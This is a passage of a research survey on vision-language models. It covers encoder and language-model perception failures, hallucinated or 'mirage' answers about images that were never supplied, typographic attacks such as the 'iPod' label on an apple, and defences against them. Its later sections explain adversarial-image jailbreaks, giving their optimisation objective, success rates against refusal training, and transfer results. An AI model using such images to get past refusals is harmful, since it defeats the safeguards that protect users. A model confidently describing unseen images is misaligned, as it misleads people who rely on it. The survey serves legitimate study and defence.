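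Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared VLMs with their own encoders on six tasks, such as judging depth and finding the same point in two pictures. The VLMs did far worse and often fell to chance. The researchers considered three explanations:

1. The visual information decays inside the language model. Probes at every layer did about as well as the encoder itself, so this wasn't the main cause.
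2. The wording of the question is at fault. Training a few extra input vectors to improve the prompt helped only a little.
3. The language model makes poor use of what it gets. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, changing the language model helped most.

The finding seems to extend beyond CLIP-based models. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested how well VLMs judge the slant of a textured surface and found the slant encoded in four models, including Chameleon, which turns images into discrete codes. But the language model isn't always the weak point. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, stopped CLIP's patches from exchanging information properly and found that the language model could largely make up for the loss.

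Tong and colleagues can also be partly right, because the two sides measured different things. The images in a CLIP-blind pair have nearly the same whole-image embedding, but LLaVA receives hundreds of patch vectors, which may differ more. Even a cosine similarity of 0.95 leaves a difference that later layers could amplify.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can find information that the model never uses. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) studied this with a matching puzzle. The first image shows four shapes, one of them marked. The second shows the same shapes in new positions, labelled A to D, and the VLM has to say which one was marked. When the shapes were nameless squiggles, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters got 41% right (chance is 25%), while a probe on the vector from which the model produces its answer got 64%.

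Zhang then removed the signal that the probe had been reading and, in another run, amplified it. Neither change moved accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The model had computed the comparison and the result was in the right position, but the output didn't depend on that result.

On photographs, much of the information was lost earlier, between the visual tokens and the answer position. When the task was to match corresponding parts of different objects, the probe on the answer position scored 43.3%, no better than the model's 43.8%. Comparing the visual tokens of the marked regions directly scored 16.3 points higher than the probe.

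Researchers also disagree about the role of names. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that VLMs match shapes much better when the shapes have names, and that teaching a model made-up names for new shapes closed much of the difference. It attributes this to the model turning each shape into a word and comparing the words. Zhang confirms that names help, but found almost the same gap between probe and answer for familiar shapes as for squiggles. Names therefore seem to make the task easier without fixing the model's failure to use the comparison.

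The probes are good evidence that open VLMs often fail to use details their encoders capture, especially when counting or distinguishing fine-grained categories. But encoders are responsible for some failures, since contrastive encoders missed small details in the large photographs used in *Clipstral*.

### Objects that aren't there

A VLM hallucinates when it describes something that the image doesn't contain. *Mirage Probes* (2026) names two common tests for invented objects, CHAIR and POPE. CHAIR checks the captions a model writes:

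CHAIR = objects mentioned that are not in the image / all objects mentioned

If a caption lists a table, a plate, a knife and a fork, but the picture has no fork, one of the four objects is made up and the score is 1/4. The earlier words are a likely cause of the error, because "a fork" would probably follow "a plate, a knife and" whatever the picture shows.

A model can lower its CHAIR score by producing shorter descriptions. POPE avoids that problem by using yes-no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?", with "yes" the correct answer to half of them. Tong and colleagues report a score of 50.0 for the original LLaVA, about what a model would get by always answering "yes", and 85.9 for LLaVA-1.5. POPE covers only the presence of objects, but later tests also cover invented attributes and relations.

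Models can also answer from expectation when an optical illusion has been altered. In one well-known type of illusion, two equal lines look unequal, and a model may have read many times that they are equal. If someone lengthens one of the lines, the right answer changes, but *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models keep the old answer after such changes. High scores on the standard versions may therefore come from memory.

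Blind and low-vision people encountered the same kinds of error in daily life when they tried Be My AI, the tool based on GPT-4V. One tester told OpenAI that the tool had very confidently described an item that wasn't on the menu. Nothing in the tone suggested a mistake, and people who rely on a description often have nothing to check it against. OpenAI's expert testers also found that GPT-4V missed characters and mathematical symbols, and sometimes merged two neighbouring labels in a diagram into a term that doesn't exist.

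Errors became rarer and less severe during the trial, and testers noticed that the tool read text better. Be My Eyes still told users not to rely on it for reading prescriptions, checking ingredient lists for allergens or crossing the street, and never to use it in place of a white cane or guide dog. Users could also switch to a human volunteer, the only one of these safeguards that can catch a mistake the tool stated confidently.

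### Answers about images nobody supplied

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 questions that refer to an image, such as a request to identify the tissue on a slide, without providing the image. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 described the missing slide as kidney tissue, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described it as heart muscle. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, Gemini 3 Pro answered 98 people.

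Asadi and colleagues call it a mirage when a model answers as if it had seen an image that was never supplied, to distinguish this from adding a false detail to a real picture. A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence made mirages more frequent, and most models produced them 90% to 100% of the time. GPT-5 judged the replies, counting each one as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interfaces, unless the prompt stated that there was an attachment.

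The medical images that models made up tended to show disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, with a prompt that said there was one attachment when there was none. Heart attacks, melanomas and other cancers were among the most common diagnoses. A user whose photograph of a mole fails to upload could therefore be told they have cancer.

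Models can also score well on image benchmarks without seeing the images. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. That ratio somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with four options, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without, a ratio of 63%. Guessing would earn 25%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to about 45%, which is still high for a test of vision.

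Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored all the leading VLMs and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since the model had no access to the X-rays, its score must come from patterns in the questions and answers. A VLM's high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it used the scan.

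Benchmark designers often try to remove questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse under that instruction than when the prompt was written as if an image were attached, so this filter leaves in many guessable questions. Asadi and colleagues instead dropped every question that any of three models had answered correctly when the prompt implied an image that wasn't there. About a quarter of the questions remained. GPT-5.1's score on a microscopy benchmark fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

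Random choice among five options would score 20%, so a score of 15.4% can't measure visual ability alone. The filter removes questions that models guess correctly and keeps those whose wording suggests a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores are only useful for comparing the models used in the filtering.

The problem extends beyond models released in 2025. In *Detect Before You Leap* (June 2026), Miah, Haque and colleagues found that 14 vision-language models answered without relevant visual evidence 57.3% to 75.0% of the time, in a test that included blank and unrelated pictures.

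### Which remedy helps with which error

If the encoder drops a detail, the model needs better visual input. Tong and colleagues added DINOv2's features to LLaVA. Blending 75% DINOv2 with 25% CLIP raised the MMVP score from 5.5% to 18.7%, but the model followed instructions less well. Alternating the two encoders' visual tokens raised the score to 16.7% without weakening instruction following. LLaVA-1.5 improved only from 24.7% to 28.0%, so adding a second encoder doesn't fully solve the problem. Larger images alone barely helped the original LLaVA on MMVP, because image size isn't what makes these questions hard.

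Cropping and enlarging the picture helps models see details that are otherwise too small, but it adds steps to every question. *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) does the zooming during training instead. It creates questions and answers from enlarged regions and trains the model to answer them from the full image, which improved the model's perception of fine detail in a single pass.

Better encoders won't help much if the language model doesn't use their output. The obvious remedy is to fine-tune the language model, and training a small part of it can be enough. Zhang identified 32 attention heads, small units that pass information between tokens, through which Qwen3-VL compares two images. Training only these heads, 0.02% of the model's parameters, recovered 25 to 28 points on matching parts of objects. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) presents a method that needs no training. It found that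 deeper layers often attend to the right part of the image even when the answer is wrong, so the method masks the rest of the image and has the model answer again. This raised accuracy in four families of VLM.

Neither approach stops a model from answering when the image is missing, blank or irrelevant. An application can check whether an image has arrived, which catches failed uploads but not blank or irrelevant pictures. Miah and colleagues built a detector that uses CLIP to compare the question with the image and withholds the answer if they don't match. It cut the rate of unsupported answers to 7.5%, but it correctly classified images as related, unrelated or blank only 83.5% of the time.

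*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trains the VLM itself to refuse such questions by pairing each one with the right image and with wrong ones. The trained model stopped answering when given a blank image. It still sometimes answered when given a real image of the right kind but from the wrong case, such as another patient's scan. It also began declining some questions it could have answered from the correct image.

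## Typographic attacks: when a written word outweighs the object

In 2021, OpenAI staff stuck a label saying "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, reported in the *Alignment Newsletter* that CLIP classified the bare apple correctly but classified the labelled one as an iPod with near certainty. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* has a similar picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" 95.5% of the probability and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI called these typographic attacks and noted that anyone with pen and paper can carry one out.

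A small change in the scores is enough. The cosines in this table are invented:

| | "apple" | "iPod" | Probability of "iPod" at a scale of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare apple | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.7% |
| Apple with the label | 0.24 | 0.28 | 98.2% |

The picture still matches "apple" nearly as well as before, but the softmax turns a lead of 0.04 into near certainty. A slightly weaker match with "apple" is expected because every embedding has length 1, so a larger component for the word leaves less for the fruit.

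### How CLIP learns to treat a word like its object

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggest that the confusion comes from the photographs people post, in which writing on packaging, signs and labels often names the thing next to it. Captions often repeat that writing. If a training batch contains fifty photographs of tins and one has the caption "peas for tonight", the word "PEAS" on the tin singles out that caption better than the tin's shape does, so learning to read lowers the loss. Treating the word like the vegetable rarely raises the loss, because few posted photographs show a tin of peas labelled "corn".

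Materzyńska and colleagues tested whether CLIP's image encoder places a written word near the object it names. Instead of using the text encoder, they printed category names on a white background and had CLIP match photographs with these pictures of words. CLIP chose the right word for 15.6% of photographs of places and 10.6% of ImageNet photographs, while guessing would get about 0.3% and 0.1%. It got 37.3% and 56.7% when the labels went through the text encoder as text, which suggests that the image encoder's representations of a word and its object overlap only partly.

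Text in an image can cause a misclassification even if it doesn't name the wrong class. OpenAI got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by writing "$$$" over the photo, which activated a neuron that responds to both piggy banks and "$$$".

CLIP can also read meaningless strings. It matched pictures of 20,000 random strings to the correct typed string 61.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for real words. Because random strings don't name objects, some of CLIP's ability to read must be separate from its knowledge of objects. In principle, someone could remove that ability and keep CLIP's other abilities.

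### Sticky notes in 1,162 photographs

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on a larger scale. Nine people photographed 660 kinds of object, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as "taxi" beside a clock. For comparison, the researchers copied every photograph and covered the writing with the colour of the note. Each model had to label each image as either the object or the written word, so guessing would score 50%.

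Across 99 CLIP-type models, the visible word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The best of OpenAI's CLIP models, which takes 336-pixel images, fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, and its answer was the written word about two times out of three. A large SigLIP model fell only from 99.7% to 87.3%. Accuracy also fell as the notes took up more of the picture. Typed words added by software lowered the CLIP-type models' accuracy more than handwriting did, by 36 points on average.

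The choice of training data made a big difference, which supports the explanation based on captions. Westerhoff and colleagues compared models of the same design trained on different selections from one pool of web data. With the notes visible, a model trained on the unfiltered pool scored 88.7%, while one trained only on the pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored highly got 71.2%. CLIP probably gives high scores to pictures that display words from their captions, so the filter would have selected examples that teach a model to read text in images.

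Several small models trained on much less data lost no accuracy when the notes were visible. They were worse at recognising the objects to begin with, at around 90%, and they probably hadn't learned to read. Among base-size models trained on the same data, one with 16-pixel patches scored 69.2%, compared with 74.7% for one with 32-pixel patches, possibly because smaller patches make handwriting easier to read.

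### When the word is good evidence

A model is sometimes right to go by the writing in an image. If a photograph shows a closed shutter under a sign that reads "Bakery", the sign is the best evidence of what the place is.

The weakness that the iPod label exploits can also raise CLIP's accuracy when the written word is correct. According to Shah, when Stanislav Fort added a handwritten label with the correct category to every test image in CIFAR-10, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. The perfect score doesn't measure how well CLIP recognises the objects themselves.

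The apple is a clear case of an attack because the question is about the object, the fruit is in plain view, and somebody added a word that contradicts it. A closed carton marked "iPod" is less clear because "a carton" and "an iPod" are both reasonable answers, depending on whether the user cares about the package or the contents. A café in a former bank, with "BANK" still carved over the door, could mislead a model even though nobody intended it to.

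Whether an answer is wrong also depends on the question, since "iPod" is the right answer to "What does the label say?" A defence that makes a model ignore all writing would protect it from the label on the apple, but would also prevent it from using the bakery's sign as evidence.

### The objection that CLIP does represent the apple

Shah cautioned against saying that CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod. In the test, CLIP had to complete a caption with one of ImageNet's categories, and "an apple with a note saying iPod" isn't one of them. CLIP may represent the whole scene even though the test can't reveal it. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that people had already shown this, because better-worded label texts made the attacks much less effective, and Shah agreed.

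Suppose the list in the invented example also includes "an apple with a note saying iPod", and this text scores 0.31. It then gets 95% of the probability, and "iPod" drops from 98% to 5%. The picture's embedding hasn't changed, but the list now includes an accurate description of the picture.

The highest score for the longer text would not be conclusive, though, because that text contains both "apple" and "iPod", and CLIP often treats a caption as an unordered bag of words. A proper test would also include the caption "an iPod with a note saying apple", to check whether CLIP distinguishes the object from the writing.

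Using many general wordings for each label doesn't solve the problem either. Westerhoff and colleagues averaged 32 templates per label, such as "a photo of a {label}", and still found the large drops in accuracy. None of those templates mentions a note, so the result doesn't refute Shah and Branwen. But a program that sorts photographs can't include a description of every word someone might write on an object.

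The contributor notes to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* report that Chelsea Voss of OpenAI confirmed that the attacks also work on linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image features. These classifiers don't use label text, so the wording of the labels can't be the whole cause, though the classifiers still have to choose from a fixed list.

The best evidence for the objection comes from probes. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote wrong category names on photographs and trained one probe to identify the object and another to identify the written word. Information about the object built up gradually across the layers. The written word became readable quite suddenly in the second half of the network, and by the last layer the probe identified it more than 99% of the time in every model they tested.

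CLIP's final embedding thus seems to represent both the object and the word. Shah was right that a wrong label doesn't prove that CLIP missed the apple. But ordinary zero-shot classification often gives the word more weight, and any system that acts on that label will still treat the apple as an iPod.

### Results for models that generate text

Unlike CLIP, which can only score the labels it is given, a VLM can describe both the apple and the note. To get comparable scores, however, Westerhoff and colleagues also gave the VLMs two options, asking, for example, whether the picture showed a clock or a taxi.

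| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

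The LLaVA models use the same OpenAI image encoder that scored 33.9% on its own. The largest LLaVA model scored 84.9%, so a good deal of information about the object must reach the language model. One likely reason is that LLaVA receives a vector for every patch, while CLIP's matching score depends on a single embedding. Westerhoff and colleagues think that a larger language model makes up for a weak encoder. Size can't be the only factor, since Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than a LLaVA model about a third as large.

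The researchers trained a LLaVA model with a different CLIP-type encoder. Used alone, this encoder loses 25 points when the notes are present, compared with 65 for OpenAI's. But the new LLaVA model was no more robust than the original, and it did worse on other tests. Adding the sentence "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the prompt made almost no difference.

Unrelated words on sticky notes are a fairly mild test. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) also used two harder sets of images. In SceneTAP, a program plans misleading text and where to place it so that the text fits naturally into the scene. In SELF, a VLM writes misleading text to suit the picture. The scores are for images with the text visible.

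| Model | SCAM photographs | SceneTAP | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 8 billion | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |

GPT-4.1 mini is nearly immune to the sticky notes but gets almost half of the SELF questions wrong. Some of those errors would occur without any text. In a sample drawn equally from the three sets, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision averaged 88.9% accuracy on the clean images and 57.1% on the attacked ones, so the text caused most of the errors in that sample.

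Lu and colleagues used the same sample to test which property of the text lowers accuracy. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the text, lowering its contrast or changing its font raised average accuracy only to 64.6%. Changing or removing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%, close to the result on clean images.

Another experiment showed that text in an image misleads a model mainly when it could answer the user's question. If the user asks what colour a cloth is, a wrong colour name can mislead the model, but a word unrelated to the question has little effect, whether or not it fits the scene.

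An image's resolution can determine which words a model reads. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues made 300 pictures in which one text in sharp outlines lies over another in soft shading. People read both texts in 96.0% of the pictures. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, usually read the outlined text, but none read more than 1% of the shaded texts correctly. When the researchers shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared, and the models read 93.7% to 100% of the shaded texts. The models failed to read a text rather than confusing a word with an object, but the result means that a model may respond to different words depending on the size of the picture it receives.

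### Removing the ability to read from CLIP

Materzyńska and colleagues looked for a part of CLIP's embedding that represents objects but not spelling. They trained a matrix W that reduces image and text embeddings from 512 numbers to 256, so the matching score becomes the cosine between Wx and Wy instead of between x and y. Training moved a picture with a word on it closer to the same picture without the word, and away from a picture of the word alone. It also pushed W towards the condition

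W Wᵀ = I

which means that the rows of W have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Such a matrix discards some directions of the embedding but doesn't distort the ones it keeps. Without this condition, accuracy on ImageNet collapsed to 12.9%.

The researchers tested the method on 180 photographs of objects with notes on them. CLIP's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2%, although the matrix had learned only from words added by software. The improvement supports the view that the embedding contains the object all along. But accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 56.7% to 50.4%. The model also lost nearly all its ability to read, as its success at matching pictures of real words with typed words fell from 76.3% to 1.4%.

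Dyslexify leaves the embedding at full size and switches off the attention heads that carry text to the class token, the slot whose output CLIP uses for matching. It works like this:

1. The researchers add words to the bottom of 10,000 photographs, so they know which patches contain text.
2. For each head, they measure what share of the class token's attention to the patches goes to those with text.
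3. Starting with the highest share, they switch off one head at a time and check accuracy on photographs with and without misleading words.
4. They keep a head switched off only if this helps against the misleading words, and they stop when ordinary accuracy has dropped by a full percentage point or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement.

In the smallest model, this procedure switched off 8 of 144 heads. On ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, accuracy on photographs with misleading words added rose by 17 to 22 points, depending on the model. The largest gain was from 46.7% to 68.8%. Accuracy on the unaltered photographs fell by less than 1 point.

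These models also lose much of their ability to read, and their accuracy on a test of recognising printed words fell by 8 to 30 points. Hufe and colleagues recommend them only where being misled by text is a bigger danger than failing to read it. One of their examples is a CLIP model that classifies skin lesions. Misleading words cut its accuracy on one set of melanoma images from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify brought it back to 81.4%.

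Finding the text in a picture and blurring it worked better than Dyslexify. For the model with the largest gain, blurring raised accuracy to 79.6%, compared with 68.8% for Dyslexify, and it barely affected results on ordinary photographs. But the software has to search every picture for text, whereas Dyslexify changes the model once and adds no processing afterwards. Blurring also makes useful text, such as a shop sign, unreadable.

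Hufe and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to get around Dyslexify. They argue that this isn't feasible because nobody can compute gradients through a choice of words. That argument seems hasty, since an attacker can also search for words by trial and error.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, found the responsible heads in less than a minute per model and without labelled examples. They draw random directions in the output of each head and calculate how much each patch contributes to a direction:

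contribution of patch j = Aⱼ (Vⱼ − F)

Here Aⱼ is the share of attention that patch j receives, Vⱼ is how strongly the patch points in the chosen direction, and F is the attention-weighted average of V over all patches. If F is 0.5, a patch with text that gets 40% of the attention and has a V of 0.9 contributes 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.16. A background patch with 10% of the attention and a V of 0.2 contributes 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.03. The method ignores negative values, compares the average contribution of patches with and without text, and selects the heads that respond to text much more than others in the same layer. It then stops those heads from passing information from the patches to the class token.

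The table shows average accuracy for five CLIP models. Defense-Prefix is an earlier method that learns an extra token to put before each label. The first three columns use existing sets of typographic attacks. For the fourth, an image generator added words to ImageNet-100 photographs in forms such as neon signs and billboards.

| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100 with words | Ordinary ImageNet-100 |
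|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Concept localisation | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

To make the comparison equal, Liu and colleagues gave Dyslexify only a small sample of images for choosing its heads. With the larger set that Hufe and colleagues used, Dyslexify reaches 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2% in the first three columns, so the small sample accounts for part of the gap. Liu and colleagues tested the altered CLIP models on ordinary classification but not on reading. The models are likely to read less well, as they do with Dyslexify, because both methods block the heads that carry text.

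Neither method is a ready solution for VLMs. Hufe and colleagues point out that LLaVA uses the patch vectors, so text can reach the language model even if the class token no longer receives it. Liu and colleagues therefore removed the output of the selected heads for all patches in seven VLMs. No model's average accuracy on questions about pictures with misleading text rose by as much as 2 points. Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters went from 70.1% to 71.7%, and the larger InternVL3.5 model didn't improve.

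### Editing the text out of the picture

QuISE changes the picture instead of the model, so it also works with closed models. The VLM lists the text it finds in the picture and picks out anything that could influence the answer, while a separate text detector locates that text. QuISE then makes two copies of the picture and replaces the selected text in each with a different word unrelated to the question or the scene. If the VLM gives the same valid answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the VLM's answer for the original picture.

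For example, suppose a mug has a note that reads "teapot", and the note reads "theory" in one copy of the image and "Tuesday" in the other. If the user asks what the object is and the model answers "mug" for both copies, QuISE returns "mug". If the user asks what the note says, the model gives different answers for the two copies, so QuISE returns the original answer, "teapot".

Across the four VLMs, QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors that the misleading text had caused. It also changed 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that had been right despite the text into wrong ones. Accuracy on all the attacked images rose from 46.8% to 78.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 72.7% to 85.8% for GPT-4.1 mini. Asking the model to inspect the picture for suspicious text before answering corrected only 18.8% to 29.2% of the errors and slightly lowered GPT-4.1 mini's overall accuracy.

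QuISE also makes models worse at questions that require reading. On two reading tests, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its normal score when QuISE compared its answers for two edited copies, but only about 40% with a single edited copy. The comparison fails when the model gives the same wrong answer for both copies. If a shop has a "CLOSED" sign and the user asks whether it is open, the model may answer "yes" both times because neither copy shows the sign. Requiring the same answer for three copies raised the share of the reading score that Qwen2.5-VL kept to 83%, but QuISE then corrected slightly fewer of the errors caused by misleading text.

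## Adversarial perturbations: images optimised to change what a model says

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a yellow and blue train, and the model described the train. After they altered the pixels slightly, it wrote "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." The altered picture still looked like a train and contained no writing. Unlike the label on the apple, this kind of adversarial perturbation doesn't need to mean anything to a person.

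### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

In an open VLM, an attacker can compute the gradient from the answer back through the language model, the connector and the encoder to every pixel. Each pixel has very little effect, but an image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 colour values. If changing any one of them by a single brightness level, out of 255, shifts some score by 0.00001, then changing all of them in the direction that raises the score raises it by about 3.4. Random noise of the same strength typically shifts the score by only about 0.006, because most of the effects cancel. So a model can cope well with grainy photographs and still fail on noise that an attacker chose using the gradient.

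Words don't allow such small steps, and a jump to another token may have a quite different effect from what the gradient predicted.

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares the number of possible image and text inputs available to an attacker. In MiniGPT-4, an open VLM unrelated to OpenAI's GPT-4, a small image takes up 32 visual tokens and could be any of about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ pictures. A text of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be any of 10¹²⁸. The larger space helps an attacker who can use gradients to search it, though it wouldn't help one who guesses blindly.

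The attacker looks for an image x′ that solves

minimise −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x′) over all images x′ in B

The yᵢ are texts the attacker wants the model to produce, and B is the set of images the attacker may use. The sum is the same kind of loss that developers use to train a VLM, but the attacker changes only the image. If a third party wants to fool an honest user, B contains only images that look like the original, but a user who attacks a chatbot directly can send an image that looks like television static.

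### What the 2023 attacks achieved

Carlini and colleagues attacked LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4 with optimised images, and every attempt produced a toxic phrase. LLaVA needed the smallest changes, about a fifth to a third the size of those needed for the others. An attempt counted as a success if the phrase appeared anywhere in the reply, which is much easier to achieve than getting useful help with a crime. The text attacks were judged by the same standard, but the best of them succeeded only 8% of the time on Vicuna, the chatbot inside LLaVA and MiniGPT-4.

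This could mean that Vicuna resists attacks through text, or that the text attacks were poor. To find out, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on problems they had already solved by brute force on GPT-2, a small language model. The best text attack solved 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as much text. The text attacks' failure against Vicuna was therefore weak evidence that Vicuna resists them, and Carlini and colleagues correctly expected a better search to succeed.

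Qi and colleagues tested how far the effect of one image extends. They optimised an image to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity as a whole. Then they paired the image with 40 harmful instructions and read the replies. The table shows how often the model followed the instructions.

| Kind of instruction | Ordinary image | Slightly altered image | Image with no limit on changes | Optimised text |
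|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on an identity group | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

None of the 66 sentences explained how to commit a crime, yet the image made the model much more likely to give such explanations. Researchers call an attack universal if it works across many requests, as this one did. It probably works because an optimised image acts like a few examples in a prompt. Earlier work had shown that developers can adapt a language model to a new task by tuning some of its input vectors without changing its weights. The altered image seems to adapt the model in the same way, making it more likely to comply with harmful requests in general, including ones the attacker never considered.

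MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, since even with an ordinary image it followed about half of the instructions about violence and disinformation. The last row of the table also covers only three instructions. A better test is a version of LLaVA based on LLaMA-2-Chat, which had much more thorough safety training. On 1,225 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, 9.2% of its outputs were toxic without an attack and 52.3% with an optimised image.

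The optimised text in the last column had 32 tokens, the same number as the image, and took about 12 times as much computing. It still did worse than the images and made the model less willing to help with violence.

All these attacks needed the weights of the whole VLM, but the attack in *Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) needed only those of the image encoder. Shayegani and colleagues optimised harmless-looking images against CLIP and paired them with vague, innocent questions. Three people judged the answers, and the attack succeeded 87% of the time on LLaVA and 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. Shayegani and colleagues point out that LLaMA-Adapter is worse at image understanding, so an attacker's image probably also conveys less to it. Its lower figure therefore isn't evidence that it is safer.

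The attack succeeded less than 1% of the time on both models when the image was optimised to match the embedding of a text instead of that of another image. The paper attributes this to the modality gap. Moving an image's embedding across that gap towards a text probably puts it where no real photograph's embedding lies, and the language model has never learned to interpret visual tokens from there.

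### The argument that images undo safety training

Carlini and colleagues, and Qi and colleagues, draw a general conclusion from such results. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. For almost any ordinary neural network and any output, an attacker who has the weights can find an input that produces the output.
2. Image input makes such inputs easy to find, because pixels vary continuously.
3. Safety training makes harmful answers unlikely on the inputs it covers, but the model can still produce them.
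4. No known defence covers all the images an attacker could construct.
5. So a model that accepts images has refusals that an attacker can reliably get around.

A decade of research on image classifiers supports the claim that harmful inputs almost always exist, though nobody has proved it for every network. Image input makes them easier to find in LLaVA and similar models. It may help attackers less with a model like Chameleon, whose discrete image codes block ordinary gradients.

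The LLaMA-2-Chat result supports the third premise well, but training a chatbot on images can weaken the refusal behaviour it learned earlier. Tests on open VLMs therefore don't show how well a model would resist attacks if its developers had trained it to refuse on images from the start.

The lack of a complete defence matters most when the attacker is the user. Most defences assume that the change to the image is small, but a user who has no need to hide the change can make a larger one.

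I find no premise here that is clearly false, but the conclusion is about less than it seems.

An attacker who has a model's weights can also remove its refusals by training it a little more, so for open models an adversarial image mainly saves the effort of that training. Adversarial images would matter much more for closed models, where the attacker can't compute gradients, but this assumes that an image optimised on one model also works on another.

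### Every model broke, but the images rarely worked elsewhere

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested that premise on more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they had built themselves. They used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and useful the replies were, a stricter measure than checking for a toxic word.

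The attack succeeded on every model tested, and safety training didn't noticeably slow it down. But an image optimised on one VLM had little or no effect on the others, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. Attacks on image classifiers often transfer better when each image is optimised against several models at once. Single images optimised against eight VLMs together broke all eight, about as quickly as they would have broken one, but still failed on every model outside the group.

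Some transfer did appear between models that were nearly the same:

- Four VLMs had the same starting weights and overlapping training data. An image optimised on one of them raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model.
- An image optimised on a VLM after one pass through its training data lost most of its effect as training went on. After three passes the score was about 40%, and that model scored about 30% with no attack at all.
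- Two VLMs started out identical, but one went through a separate first stage that trained only the connector. Nothing transferred from the other model to this one.

Images optimised on eight close relatives of a target model transferred to it almost fully, except when the target was the model with the separate connector stage. An attacker would rarely have that many close relatives of a commercial model.

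Qi and colleagues had seemed to find more transfer. Their images optimised on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, and from 9.2% to 17.9% on LLaVA. These figures look better than those for a jailbreak would, partly because they count toxic wording in reply to prompts that invite it, which is easier to get than useful help with a harmful request. Qi and colleagues also reported the best of several images for each pair of models. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP share a language model, although Schaeffer and colleagues found that sharing one didn't improve transfer on their stricter measure.

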